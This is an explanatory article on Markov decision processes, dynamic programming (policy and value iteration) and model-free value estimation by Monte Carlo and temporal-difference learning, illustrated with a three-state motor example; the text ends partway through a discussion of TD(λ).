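# Dynamic programming and model-free reinforcement learning when transitions and rewards are unknown

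## The decision problem, and what it means for the model to be unknown

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing a sequence of actions when each action affects what happens later and the only feedback is a numerical reward. Dynamic programming, an older family of methods for the same problem, computes the best course of action but needs a complete description of the environment: how likely each outcome of each action is, and what reward follows. Engineers seldom have such a description of a robot, a power grid or a patient. Reinforcement learning methods work from observed outcomes instead, and much of the theory concerns how well they can do without the description and how much data that takes.

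### States, actions, rewards and values

Both fields state the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent (the program or controller that makes the choices) observes the current state s of its environment and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and observes a new state s′. The model consists of two functions. The transition function p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

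The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. For example, if a motor's chance of overheating depends on how long it has been running, the state must include running time as well as temperature.

A motor with three states, Cool, Warm and Broken, and two speeds, Slow and Fast, is small enough to work through by hand.

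| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Slow | 1 | Cool |
| Cool | Fast | 2 | Cool or Warm, probability ½ each |
| Warm | Slow | 1 | Cool or Warm, probability ½ each |
| Warm | Fast | −10 | Broken |

Broken is a terminal state. No action leads out of it and no further reward follows.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Fast when Cool, Slow when Warm" is a policy. Comparing policies requires a single score for a stream of rewards, usually a discounted sum in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The motor has γ = 0.9, so a reward about seven steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and roughly 1/(1−γ) = 10 steps ahead matter. A Cool motor that runs Slow forever has a discounted sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Van Otterlo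 and Wiering, in *Reinforcement Learning and Markov Decision Processes*, interpret γ as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or just as a way to keep an infinite sum finite.

The same policy can produce very different sums, because outcomes are random, and different choices after the same start can too. Suppose a Cool motor runs Fast and turns Warm. If it then runs Slow, cools down and stays on Slow for good, the total is 2 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 11. If it runs Fast again, the total is 2 − 9 = −7. The state value V^π(s) is the average of such totals over all the runs that policy π can produce from state s:

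V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same average, except that the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. In the motor example, Q^π(Warm, Fast) is −10 under every policy because nothing comes after Broken. Averaging Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s gives V^π(s).

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is best from every state, and V* and Q* denote its values. If p and r are known, one can compute them from the Bellman equations, which relate the value of each state to the values of its successors. An agent that knows Q* can just take the action with the highest Q* value, whereas an agent that knows only V* needs p to work out where each action is likely to lead. Van Otterlo and Wiering explain that this is why methods for unknown p and r usually learn Q.

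### Four kinds of access to an environment

"The model is unknown" can mean several things, depending on how the learner may collect data. This section starts with the case in which the model is fully known.

A learner that is given the full functions p and r needs no data. It can compute a good policy from them, a process usually called planning, and with enough computing time it can get as close to the optimum as one likes. The calculation weights every outcome, however rare, by its correct probability.

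A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action requested. An agent can query it for Fast in the Warm state a thousand times without breaking a motor. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a generative model removes the need for exploration, the effort of reaching unfamiliar states and trying unfamiliar actions. But the agent must now estimate the probabilities from samples. A hundred queries for Fast in the Cool state will return Warm fifty times, give or take five. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a thousand queries.

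In live interaction, the agent can act only in its current state and must continue from wherever that action leads. Van Otterlo and Wiering illustrate this with a made-up run. The agent takes action 2 in state 65, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. Its next action happens to lead back to state 65, where it takes action 2 again, but receives 5 and lands in state 44. With a generative model, the agent could have run that second trial immediately, without first having to return to state 65. The restriction is harsher for the motor, because trying Fast in the Warm state ends the run, and a second trial needs a second motor.

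Theorists often relax the assumption of live interaction by letting the agent start again after each episode, a run of limited length. A local simulator goes further by allowing a return to any state the agent has already visited, though not a jump to a new one. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) credits this ability for the success of Go-Explore, an algorithm that did very well on Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that almost all work on algorithms still assumes the agent can only move forward within a run, even though simulators are widely available.

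In the worst case, a learner that cannot reset provably needs more samples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, considers a learner that must pick a nearly best policy from a given set, which may not contain the optimal policy. With a generative model or a local simulator, the number of samples needed scales with the set's "spanning capacity", a measure of its complexity. With live episodes alone, for some sets the number grows faster than any polynomial in that measure.

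The most limited form of access is a fixed log of past transitions produced by some earlier policy. Each entry records a state, action, reward and next state, and the learner cannot try any actions itself. If a cautious operator always ran the motor on Slow, the log has no entry for Fast, so it is equally consistent with a motor that Fast wrecks at once and one that Fast never harms. Chen and colleagues note that the log may cover too little, and that the policy being evaluated may behave differently from the one that produced the data. Logs still matter because they are often what people have. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) recommends using data from earlier deployments to choose and initialise a learning algorithm when extensive live interaction is infeasible.

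Each kind of access is enough to simulate the one below it. Drawing samples from p gives a generative model, chaining queries to a generative model gives a live run, and recording a live run gives a log. None of these steps can be exactly reversed. The ranking is least strict between live interaction and logs, because a skilled operator's log may contain states that a beginner would need a very long time to reach. A good log can therefore be more useful than a short period of live trials.

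### Two ways for the reward to be unknown

An agent may receive a correct reward after every action without knowing the reward function r. One trial of an action in a state reveals r(s,a) if rewards are noiseless. Otherwise, the agent can average the rewards from several trials. Estimating the transition probabilities p is harder because the agent needs a probability for every possible next state, for each state and action.

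Much of the theory therefore takes r as given. Chen and colleagues do so throughout their book, while noting that the assumption is not essential, and they prove a bound that helps explain why. Suppose p is correct and the estimate of r is off by at most δ for every state and action. With discounting, the error in any policy's value is then at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ). An agent that plans with the estimated rewards may overrate its own policy by this amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the value of its policy is at most 2δ/(1−γ) below that of the best. For the motor, reward errors of 0.1 lower the value it achieves by at most 2.

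In the other case, the designers have no correct reward function to give. Van Otterlo and Wiering raise this problem with the question "where do the numbers come from?" Rewards are easy to set for a game with wins, draws and losses. In other tasks, designers must choose the relative sizes of the rewards carefully, because a large penalty on the way to a small gain can outweigh the gain. Any reward function has an optimal policy, they note, but that policy solves the intended problem only if the function matches the intended goal.

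For example, suppose the motor's designers want to save energy, so they set the reward to −1 for every step at either speed and forget to penalize breakage. The optimal policy is then to run Fast until the motor breaks, which scores about −2.6 from Cool because a broken motor uses no energy. Running Slow forever scores −10. More data would not help, since every sample already contains the reward the designers specified. The bound of 2δ/(1−γ) still holds, but nobody knows δ, and it may be large. On a physical machine, someone also has to build the sensors that measure the reward.

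### Model-based and model-free methods

A model-based method estimates p and r from samples and then plans with the estimate. A model-free method learns values or a policy from the samples without estimating or storing p and r. For the motor, a model-based learner might record that Fast in the Cool state has led to Cool eleven times and to Warm nine times. A model-free learner keeps a single number for that state and action, its current estimate of Q, and adjusts it after each trial. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes model-free methods as typically simpler and more flexible, and as more common in reinforcement learning with neural networks.

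The line between model-based and model-free algorithms is hard to draw. A program that stored every observed transition, without ever computing a probability, would still hold all the information in an estimated model. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, admitted that they could not draw a firm line by intuition, and chose a definition based on memory that they called "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". With S states and A actions, a full table of p has S²A entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An algorithm counts as model-free if its memory is always o(S²A), which means that its memory becomes a vanishing fraction of S²A as the problem grows. A table of Q qualifies because it has only SA entries. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, the table of p has a billion entries and the table of Q has 100,000.

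Chen and colleagues use the same criterion but require it to hold however many samples the learner has collected, which excludes the program that saves everything. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses an algorithm whose memory grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so when ε is small it needs far more memory than ordinary methods of either kind.

Computing time usually follows the same pattern as memory. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) compares Q-learning, the standard model-free method, with UCBVI, a model-based one. To plan, UCBVI sums over all possible next states for every state and action, which takes on the order of S²A operations, while Q-learning changes one number per step. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) also counts the computation needed to constantly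 update the estimated p.

Under the memory criterion, a method can be model-free even if it has a model, in the ordinary sense, of part of its environment. For example, the 2026 comparison also lists as model-free a variant of Q-learning that stores transition probabilities for the part of the state that the agent can control. This variant can meet the criterion if that part is small enough. The S²A figure for a model's memory is also a worst case. If each action can lead to only a few next states, as with the motor, a model takes little more memory than a table of Q.

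Older texts use the terms differently. Van Otterlo and Wiering use "model-based" for dynamic programming with a model known beforehand and "model-free" for reinforcement learning in general. In current usage, both terms describe learners that start without p and r. They also describe only the algorithm, regardless of where its samples come from. Q-learning trained in a simulator is still model-free, even though the simulator's programmers had to specify how the environment behaves, because the algorithm uses the simulator only to generate transitions.

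### Origins

Planning methods came first. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming and introduced the Markov decision process (MDP), and in 1960 Ronald Howard added policy iteration, which improves a policy in repeated rounds. Research on learning developed largely separately. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its rating of a position towards the ratings of later ones, and in 1988 Richard Sutton turned that idea into a general method of prediction, temporal-difference learning. Chris Watkins, then at Philips Research Labs in England, did much to connect the two lines of work. In *Turing Award 2025*, a web page written after Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto won that prize, Watkins recalls reading a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on balancing a pole, and then looking for a theory to explain why its algorithm worked. He found it in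 the company library, in a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, who assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins asked what an agent in an unknown MDP could learn, and how much it would have to remember. His Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming done in small steps from experience, and it introduced Q-learning with a sketch of a proof that the method converges. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992.

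## Dynamic programming, and where it uses the model

Dynamic programming applies when p and r are fully specified. It uses the fact that the discounted sum of rewards from a state equals the first reward plus γ times the discounted sum from the next state. Each state's value therefore depends on the values of the states that can follow it. Writing this relationship for every state gives a system of equations that a computer can solve.

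### The two Bellman equations

For a fixed policy π, the Bellman equation is

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

The value of a state under π is the expected reward from the agent's next action plus γ times the average value of the state it lands in. Actions are weighted by the policy's probabilities, and next states by p. The Markov assumption matters here because V^π(s′) has to be the same however the agent reached s′.

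There is one equation for each state. For a motor that always runs Slow, they are

V(Cool) = 1 + 0.9 V(Cool)

V(Warm) = 1 + 0.9 [ ½ V(Cool) + ½ V(Warm) ]

Both values come out at 10, which makes sense because Slow pays 1 per step in either state.

The Bellman optimality equation is about the best achievable values, and no policy appears in it:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

Read aloud: the best value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average best value of the next state, for whichever action makes that total largest. Bellman's justification was his "principle of optimality". Wherever the first action leads, the remaining actions of an optimal plan must be optimal from there, since otherwise one could swap in better ones. For action values, the maximum moves inside the average:

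Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear, so ordinary algebra can solve them. The optimality equations are nonlinear because they include a maximum over actions, so the usual methods approach the solution iteratively.

### Policy evaluation and policy iteration

Policy evaluation means computing V^π for a given policy π. The solution is V^π = (I − γP)⁻¹ r^π, where P is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under π, r^π is the vector of expected rewards, and I is the identity matrix. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, proves that the inverse exists whenever γ is below 1 and says the computation takes about S³ operations for S states. That is manageable for about a thousand states.

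For around a million states, Ye suggests an iterative method instead. It starts from any guess, uses the old values to compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats until the values barely change. Each replacement is called a full backup because it averages over every possible next state. It also bootstraps, meaning that it builds one estimate from others. For the motor that always runs Slow, starting from zero gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on towards 10.

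Howard's policy iteration uses evaluation to find better policies. After evaluating the current policy π, it computes Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) for every action in every state, and in each state it switches to the action with the highest value. It then evaluates the new policy and repeats the process.

Suppose the motor starts with a bad policy, Fast in both states. A Warm motor breaks at once, so V(Warm) = −10, and V(Cool) works out at about −4.5. With these values, Slow scores −3.1 in the Cool state and −5.5 in the Warm state, better than Fast in both cases, so the new policy is to run Slow always. Its values are 10 and 10. Now Fast in the Cool state scores 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which beats 10, while Fast in the Warm state still scores −10. The third policy is therefore Fast when Cool, Slow when Warm. Its equations are

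V(Cool) = 2 + 0.45 [ V(Cool) + V(Warm) ]

V(Warm) = 1 + 0.45 [ V(Cool) + V(Warm) ]

The two values differ by 1, and substituting gives V(Cool) = 15.5 and V(Warm) = 14.5. In the next round, Slow is worth only 14.95 in the Cool state, nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

Fast is the right action for a Cool motor, but it was rejected in the first round because its value was calculated under a policy that would also run the motor Fast once Warm, and break it. The best action may not have the highest value under a poor policy, and it takes another round to correct the choice.

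The policy never gets worse between rounds. If following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout, then following the new policy for two steps before returning is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating this argument indefinitely shows that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. With A actions in each of S states, there are only A^S deterministic policies, so the policy can improve only finitely many times. When it stops improving, its values satisfy the optimality equation, so it is optimal. A program should keep the old action when there is a tie, because otherwise it could switch between equally good policies forever.

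Although A^S is large, policy iteration usually needs few rounds. Hollanders, Gerencsér and colleagues (2014), in *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration*, describe it as usually the most efficient method in practice, although the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For 20 states with two actions each, the leading term of their upper bound is about 105,000 rounds. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, first published in 1995, show that the running time is polynomial when the discount γ is fixed, so it can grow exponentially only if γ gets ever closer to 1 or there is no discount.

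Policy iteration can also take far more rounds if it changes the action in only one state per round, rather than in every state it can improve. Littman and colleagues discuss a family of problems, devised by Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon, for a version that always changes the action in the lowest-numbered state it can improve. With N states, this version goes through 2^(N/2−2) policies, about 280 trillion for N = 100, even though the starting policy differs from the optimal one in a single state.

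### Value iteration, and why it converges

Value iteration turns the optimality equation into an update rule, without a separate evaluation step. For every state, it computes the right-hand side from the current values and stores the maximum over actions. One pass through all the states is a sweep. With all values starting at zero, the motor example gives the following scores, and the highest score in each state becomes its new value.

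| Sweep | Cool, Slow | Cool, Fast | Warm, Slow | Warm, Fast | New values (Cool, Warm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −10 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.35 | 2.35 | −10 | (3.35, 2.35) |
| 3 | 4.015 | 4.565 | 3.565 | −10 | (4.565, 3.565) |
| 10 | 9.72 | 10.27 | 9.27 | −10 | (10.27, 9.27) |
| Limit | 14.95 | 15.5 | 14.5 | −10 | (15.5, 14.5) |

The values converge to the same pair that policy iteration found, with Fast best when Cool and Slow best when Warm. Both values are 13.5 too low after the first sweep, 12.15 too low after the second, and 10.935 too low after the third. Each further sweep multiplies the error by exactly 0.9.

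In general, a sweep multiplies the error by at most γ. Suppose V and U are any two guesses at the values, and d is the largest difference between them in any state. After one backup of each, subtracting the two scores for a given state and action cancels the reward and leaves γ times the average of V(s′) − U(s′) over the next states. An average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them, so the two scores differ by at most γd. Since this holds for every action, the highest scores also differ by at most γd. For example, the guesses (0, 0) and (100, 0) for the motor are 100 apart. One sweep turns them into (2, 1) and (91, 46), which are 89 apart.

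An operation that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. The optimality equation has at most one solution, because a sweep leaves every solution unchanged but would bring any two closer together. Since V* is that solution, each sweep multiplies the distance to V* by at most γ, whatever the starting guess. The same proof, without the maximum, covers policy evaluation.

Chen and colleagues derive from this that an error of at most ε takes no more than

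1/(1−γ) × ln(starting error / ε)

sweeps. For the motor and ε = 0.01 the bound is 74 sweeps, and 70 are in fact enough. The numbers of states and actions do not appear in the formula. The discount factor does, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is at least ten times as large. At γ = 1 the argument gives nothing, and the Slow motor, which earns 1 per step forever, has no finite value at all. Problems without a discount can still have well-defined values if the process is sure to end.

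A program that does not know V* cannot measure its error directly, but it can bound the error using how much the last sweep changed the values. If no value changed by more than c, the remaining error is at most γc/(1−γ), and the policy that looks best under those values loses at most twice that. Littman and colleagues give the rule of stopping once the change falls below ε(1−γ)/(2γ), which guarantees a policy within ε of the best. For the motor, this rule takes 55 sweeps to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, although the policy that looked best was already optimal after the first sweep.

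Value iteration is not always that quick. Littman and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent either takes a one-off penalty of γ²/(1−γ) now or takes no penalty now and a penalty of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the one-off penalty is 8.1 and the repeated penalties add up to 9, so the one-off penalty is better. Value iteration started from zero counts one more future penalty with each sweep, so it prefers the repeated penalties for about 22 sweeps, or about 460 when γ = 0.99. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) gives examples in which the number of sweeps grows exponentially with the number of actions even though γ stays fixed. This does not contradict the bound of Chen and colleagues, because value iteration can take very many sweeps to separate two nearly equal actions, but by then the choice between them hardly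 affects the value.

Value iteration is policy iteration that does only one backup in each evaluation step instead of evaluating the policy completely. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that policy iteration takes fewer rounds in practice but that each round can require too much computation, and that some practitioners prefer a compromise with a few backups per evaluation.

### Where p and r enter

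Every backup adds the immediate reward r(s,a) and averages the values of the next states with weights p(s′|s,a). Policy evaluation needs r and p only for the actions the policy takes. Policy improvement and value iteration need them for every action in every state, including actions a sensible agent would never take. The −10 in the table above comes from the written description of the motor, so the calculation can use it without damaging the motor.

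Dynamic programming uses the model again after the values have converged, because choosing an action from V* also requires p and r. A controller that stores only the state values 15.5 and 14.5 must compute −10 for Fast and 1 + 0.45 × 30 = 14.5 for Slow before it can choose an action for a Warm motor. Storing the four Q* values removes this step, but computing them by dynamic programming also requires p and r.

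Linear programming, a general method for optimizing under linear constraints, also solves MDPs, without sweeps. For the motor, it minimizes V(Cool) + V(Warm) while keeping each value at least as high as the score of every action in that state. This gives four constraints, one per row of the motor's description, and the solution is again 15.5 and 14.5. The constraints are built from p and r, so this method needs the same information.

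Ye calls policy iteration and value iteration "model-based reinforcement learning" because they start from known p and r, so the older usage that van Otterlo and Wiering follow is still in use.

None of this means that the Bellman equations stop being true when p is unknown. A real motor has some probability of warming up when it runs Fast, whether or not anyone has measured it, and its true values satisfy the equations with that probability in them. What fails is the calculation. Let q be the chance that running Fast turns a Cool motor Warm, with everything else as before. The equation for a Cool motor running Fast is then

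V(Cool) = 2 + 0.9 [ (1−q) V(Cool) + q V(Warm) ]

An engineer who does not know q cannot compute the right-hand side, even with the correct value of V(Warm). The solution ranges from 20 if Fast never warms the motor to about 13.8 if it always does. Fast is still the better choice for a Cool motor at every q from 0 to 1, which is some reason to try methods that learn what to do without first working out p.

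The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is an average, so it can be estimated from samples when p is unknown. Moll's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning for Economists*, illustrate this with a single random quantity, whose mean can be calculated exactly if its distribution is known and estimated by averaging draws if it is not. Sample backups similarly use an observed next state in place of the weighted sum. One can also estimate p from the draws and run dynamic programming on the estimate. Q-learning corresponds more closely to value iteration, as Ye notes, so Moll's description of all reinforcement learning algorithms as policy iteration with sampling in the evaluation step is a little too broad.

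### When knowing the model is not enough

A complete and correct model can still be useless for dynamic programming if the problem is too big. One sweep of value iteration takes about S²A operations, one for each entry in a full table of p. A modern computer can easily handle the billion entries in the earlier example.

The difficulty is that S grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. A state usually consists of several variables, and S is the product of the number of values each can take. Suppose a factory has twenty motors on one power supply, so the operator has to choose their speeds together. If each motor has three states and two speeds, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint states and 2²⁰, or about a million, joint actions. S²A is then about 10²⁵, and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about five months for one sweep. Bellman called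 this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It also occurs when continuous variables are divided into a grid. With 100 levels for each of five variables, the grid has 10 billion points.

The model of the twenty motors is easy to write down as one table of four rows, plus whatever rule describes the shared power supply. Littman and colleagues point out that the standard result that MDPs can be solved in polynomial time holds only if the description lists every state separately. If the description uses variables instead, a polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. Without the shared supply, the twenty motors would be twenty separate problems, each with the solution above, so this kind of independence can make a problem much easier to solve.

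Go is a more extreme case, because its rules are short and completely known. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, which according to MathWorld allows about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² arrangements. Only about one in a hundred is legal, and Ye gives the number of states as roughly 10¹⁷⁰. Each position has at most a few hundred moves, and the rules determine the board that results from each move. A program needs no probabilities for the opponent's replies if it assumes the opponent will pick the one that is worst for the program. A single backup is therefore easy, but a sweep is infeasible. Even at a billion billion positions per second, it would take about 10¹⁵² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Chess has far fewer positions, but still far too many to sweep.

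Dynamic programming can avoid full sweeps. It still converges if it updates the states in any order, as long as it keeps updating all of them, and it can use each new value immediately. For the motor, updating Cool first and then using its new value of 2 gives Warm a value of 1.9 after one sweep instead of 1. If the starting state is known, a program can concentrate on the states it is likely to reach from there. Littman and colleagues mention one such algorithm, real-time dynamic programming, which can find an optimal policy without necessarily considering the whole state space.

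Another response is to replace the table of values with a function that has far fewer adjustable numbers, such as a neural network. Ye describes a version of value iteration that samples states, computes a full backup for each, and trains a network to reproduce the results. It still uses p and r, but only at the sampled states. The guarantee from the contraction argument no longer applies directly, because the network only approximates each backup.

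The average inside each backup can also have too many terms to compute. When all twenty motors are Warm and running Slow, there are about a million possible next joint states, but a simulator can sample one with twenty random draws, one per motor. Methods that learn from samples are therefore useful even when p is known exactly.

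## Estimating values from experience: Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods estimate the values of a fixed policy π from the states and rewards that an agent observes while following π, without using p. Unless stated otherwise, the motor's policy here is Fast when Cool and Slow when Warm. Its true values are 15.5 for Cool and 14.5 for Warm.

### Replacing an average with samples

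Suppose an engineer already has those two values and wants the average value of the state that follows Fast in the Cool state. With p, the answer is ½ × 15.5 + ½ × 14.5 = 15. Without p, the engineer can run the motor and average the results. If the first three trials lead to Warm, Cool and Cool, the running average is 14.5, then 15, then 15.17, and with more trials it settles near 15. The engineer does not need to keep the old results, because

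new average = old average + (1/n) × (new sample − old average)

where n is the number of samples so far.

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, solved a more general problem. An experimenter can set a quantity x and observe a noisy response. The expected response changes in one direction as x increases, but its formula is unknown, and the experimenter wants the x at which it equals a given number. Robbins and Monro gave a rule for choosing successive values of x that converge, in probability, to the right one. Chen and colleagues describe the form of this method that reinforcement learning uses. The aim is to find an x for which F(x) = x, when nobody can compute F but each trial returns a noisy sample that equals F(x) on average. The rule is

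x ← x + α (sample − x)

where the step size α is between 0 and 1. The running average is the special case in which F(x) is the same number for every x and α = 1/n.

The step sizes have to shrink, but not too fast. *Sample-based MDP solutions*, a set of course notes, gives the usual conditions:

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The first condition lets the estimate move as far as necessary from a bad starting guess. Steps of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on violate it, so the weight on the starting guess never falls below about 29%. The second condition makes the noise in the estimate shrink to zero. A constant step of ½ violates it, because the latest sample always makes up half of the estimate. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions.

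### Monte Carlo evaluation

The return from a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent receives from that point to the end of the run. V^π(s) is defined as the average return from s, so the simplest way to estimate it, called Monte Carlo evaluation, is to follow π many times and average the returns. This method does not use the Bellman equation, so it remains valid even if the states are not Markov.

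For example, suppose the motor runs Fast in both states, and one episode goes Cool, Cool, Warm, Broken with rewards 2, 2 and −10. Working backwards, we get a return of −10 from Warm, 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7 from the second visit to Cool, and 2 + 0.9 × (−7) = −4.3 from the first visit. First-visit Monte Carlo records only −4.3 for Cool, while every-visit Monte Carlo records both −4.3 and −7.

First-visit estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Every-visit estimates are biased but converge to the right value, and according to *Sample-based MDP solutions* they usually have a smaller mean squared error. The bias can be large when there is little data. For example, the true value of Cool under this policy is about −4.5, but the every-visit estimate from a single run averages about −5.7.

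A program can also move its estimate part of the way towards each new return G:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

Either way, it has to wait for the end of the run. Under the policy of Fast when Cool, Slow when Warm, the motor never breaks, so the run never ends. Discounting allows an early stop. Rewards are at most 2 per step, so everything after the first 51 steps adds less than 0.1 to the return. Waiting 51 steps for one sample is still slow.

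### The TD(0) update

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, avoids the wait by applying the method of Robbins and Monro to the Bellman equation. Here F is the full backup under π, and V^π is the solution of F(V) = V. An agent without p can take one step, observe the reward r and next state s′, and use r + γV(s′) as its sample of F(V). This gives the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

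The sum r + γV(s′) is the TD target, and the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the TD error. TD(0), the simplest version of the method, updates V(s) after every step.

Suppose the motor starts Cool, both estimates start at zero, and α = 0.5. Three steps might go as follows.

| State, reward, next state | TD target | TD error | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, 2, Warm | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 2 | V(Cool) = 1 |
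| Warm, 1, Cool | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 1.9 | V(Warm) = 0.95 |
| Cool, 2, Cool | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 | 1.9 | V(Cool) = 1.95 |

The second update uses the result of the first. The value of Broken is always 0, so the target for a step that breaks the motor is just the reward.

On average, the TD target equals the full backup of the current estimates. To see this, hold V fixed and average the target over the possible next states. State s′ follows with probability p(s′|s,a), so the average is

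E[r + γV(s′)] = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The right-hand side is the full backup for action a. If the policy is random, averaging over its actions gives the full backup under π. The probabilities are still in the equation, but the environment applies them by drawing each next state from p. Just before the third update above, the estimates were 1 for Cool and 0.95 for Warm. The target would therefore be 2.9 if the motor stayed Cool and 2.855 if it turned Warm, which averages 2.8775. A full backup gives the same number, 2 + 0.45 × (1 + 0.95).

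*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains why the targets in Monte Carlo, dynamic programming and TD learning are all estimates. The Monte Carlo target uses one sampled return in place of the average. The dynamic programming target uses the current V(s′) in place of the true value. The TD target is an estimate for both reasons.

The step-size conditions also apply to TD(0). With α = 1, each target replaces the old estimate. Even if the motor's estimates started at their true values, the next update in the Cool state would move V(Cool) to 15.95 or 15.05, and the estimates would never converge.

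Learning can be slow even when the step sizes meet the conditions. Suppose a generative model supplies one sample for each state in every round, and the motor's estimates start at zero. With steps of 1/n, the estimates are still about 3.5 too low on average after a million rounds. The targets start too low and rise only as the estimates rise, and by then the steps are tiny. Chen and colleagues use steps that shrink more slowly, roughly 1/(1 + c(1−γ)n) for a constant c. With c = 1, the average error falls to about 0.15 after a thousand rounds. They prove that with such steps, suitably chosen, TD learning needs as few samples from a generative model as any method can, up to logarithmic factors.

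The same kind of update can estimate Q^π, which is more useful for choosing actions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that Q^π is also the unique solution of a Bellman equation whose backup is a contraction.

### Bias, variance and TD(λ)

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and TD learning with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway after 20 minutes, the driver expects to need another 15, for a total of 35. The driver then gets stuck behind a truck and raises the predicted total to 40. The drive ends up taking 43 minutes, 8 more than predicted at the highway exit. With a step size of ½, Monte Carlo raises the estimate for the exit by 4 minutes once the driver is home. TD raises it by 2.5 minutes as soon as the driver is behind the truck, because the predicted total has gone up by 5.

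The 8-minute error is the sum of the later changes in the prediction, 5 + 3 + 0. With discounting, the general formula is

G − V(s_t) = δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + γ²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t is the TD error at step t and the estimates stay fixed during the run. A Monte Carlo update therefore uses all the later TD errors, while a TD(0) update uses only the first.

This is why Monte Carlo targets vary more. At the motor's true values, every TD error is either +0.45 or −0.45, with equal probability, so the TD target has a variance of 0.45² = 0.2025. The return also includes the TD errors from all later steps, so its variance is 0.2025 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), about 1.07, more than five times as large.

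The Monte Carlo return is an unbiased estimate of V^π, whatever the current value estimates are. The TD target is an unbiased sample of the backup, but the backup is computed from the current estimates and is usually wrong when they are, which makes the target a biased estimate of V^π. *Model-Free Prediction*, a set of lecture slides, notes that this makes TD more sensitive to the initial values than Monte Carlo, but that TD is usually more efficient.

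Targets between these two can be built from n-step returns. An n-step return adds n observed rewards to the current estimate for the state reached. With n = 1 this is the TD(0) target, and with n large enough to reach the end of the run it is the Monte Carlo return. TD(λ) averages the n-step returns for all n, giving each a weight of (1−λ)λ^(n−1), where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, and as λ approaches 1 the average approaches the Monte Carlo return. When the update is written as a sum of TD errors, TD(λ) multiplies each later error by γλ per step of delay, while the Monte Carlo update multiplies it by γ.

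Suppose both of the motor's estimates are 10 too low, at 5.5 and 4.5. The target for a Cool motor then has the following average and spread.

| λ | Average target (true value 15.5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 1.03 |

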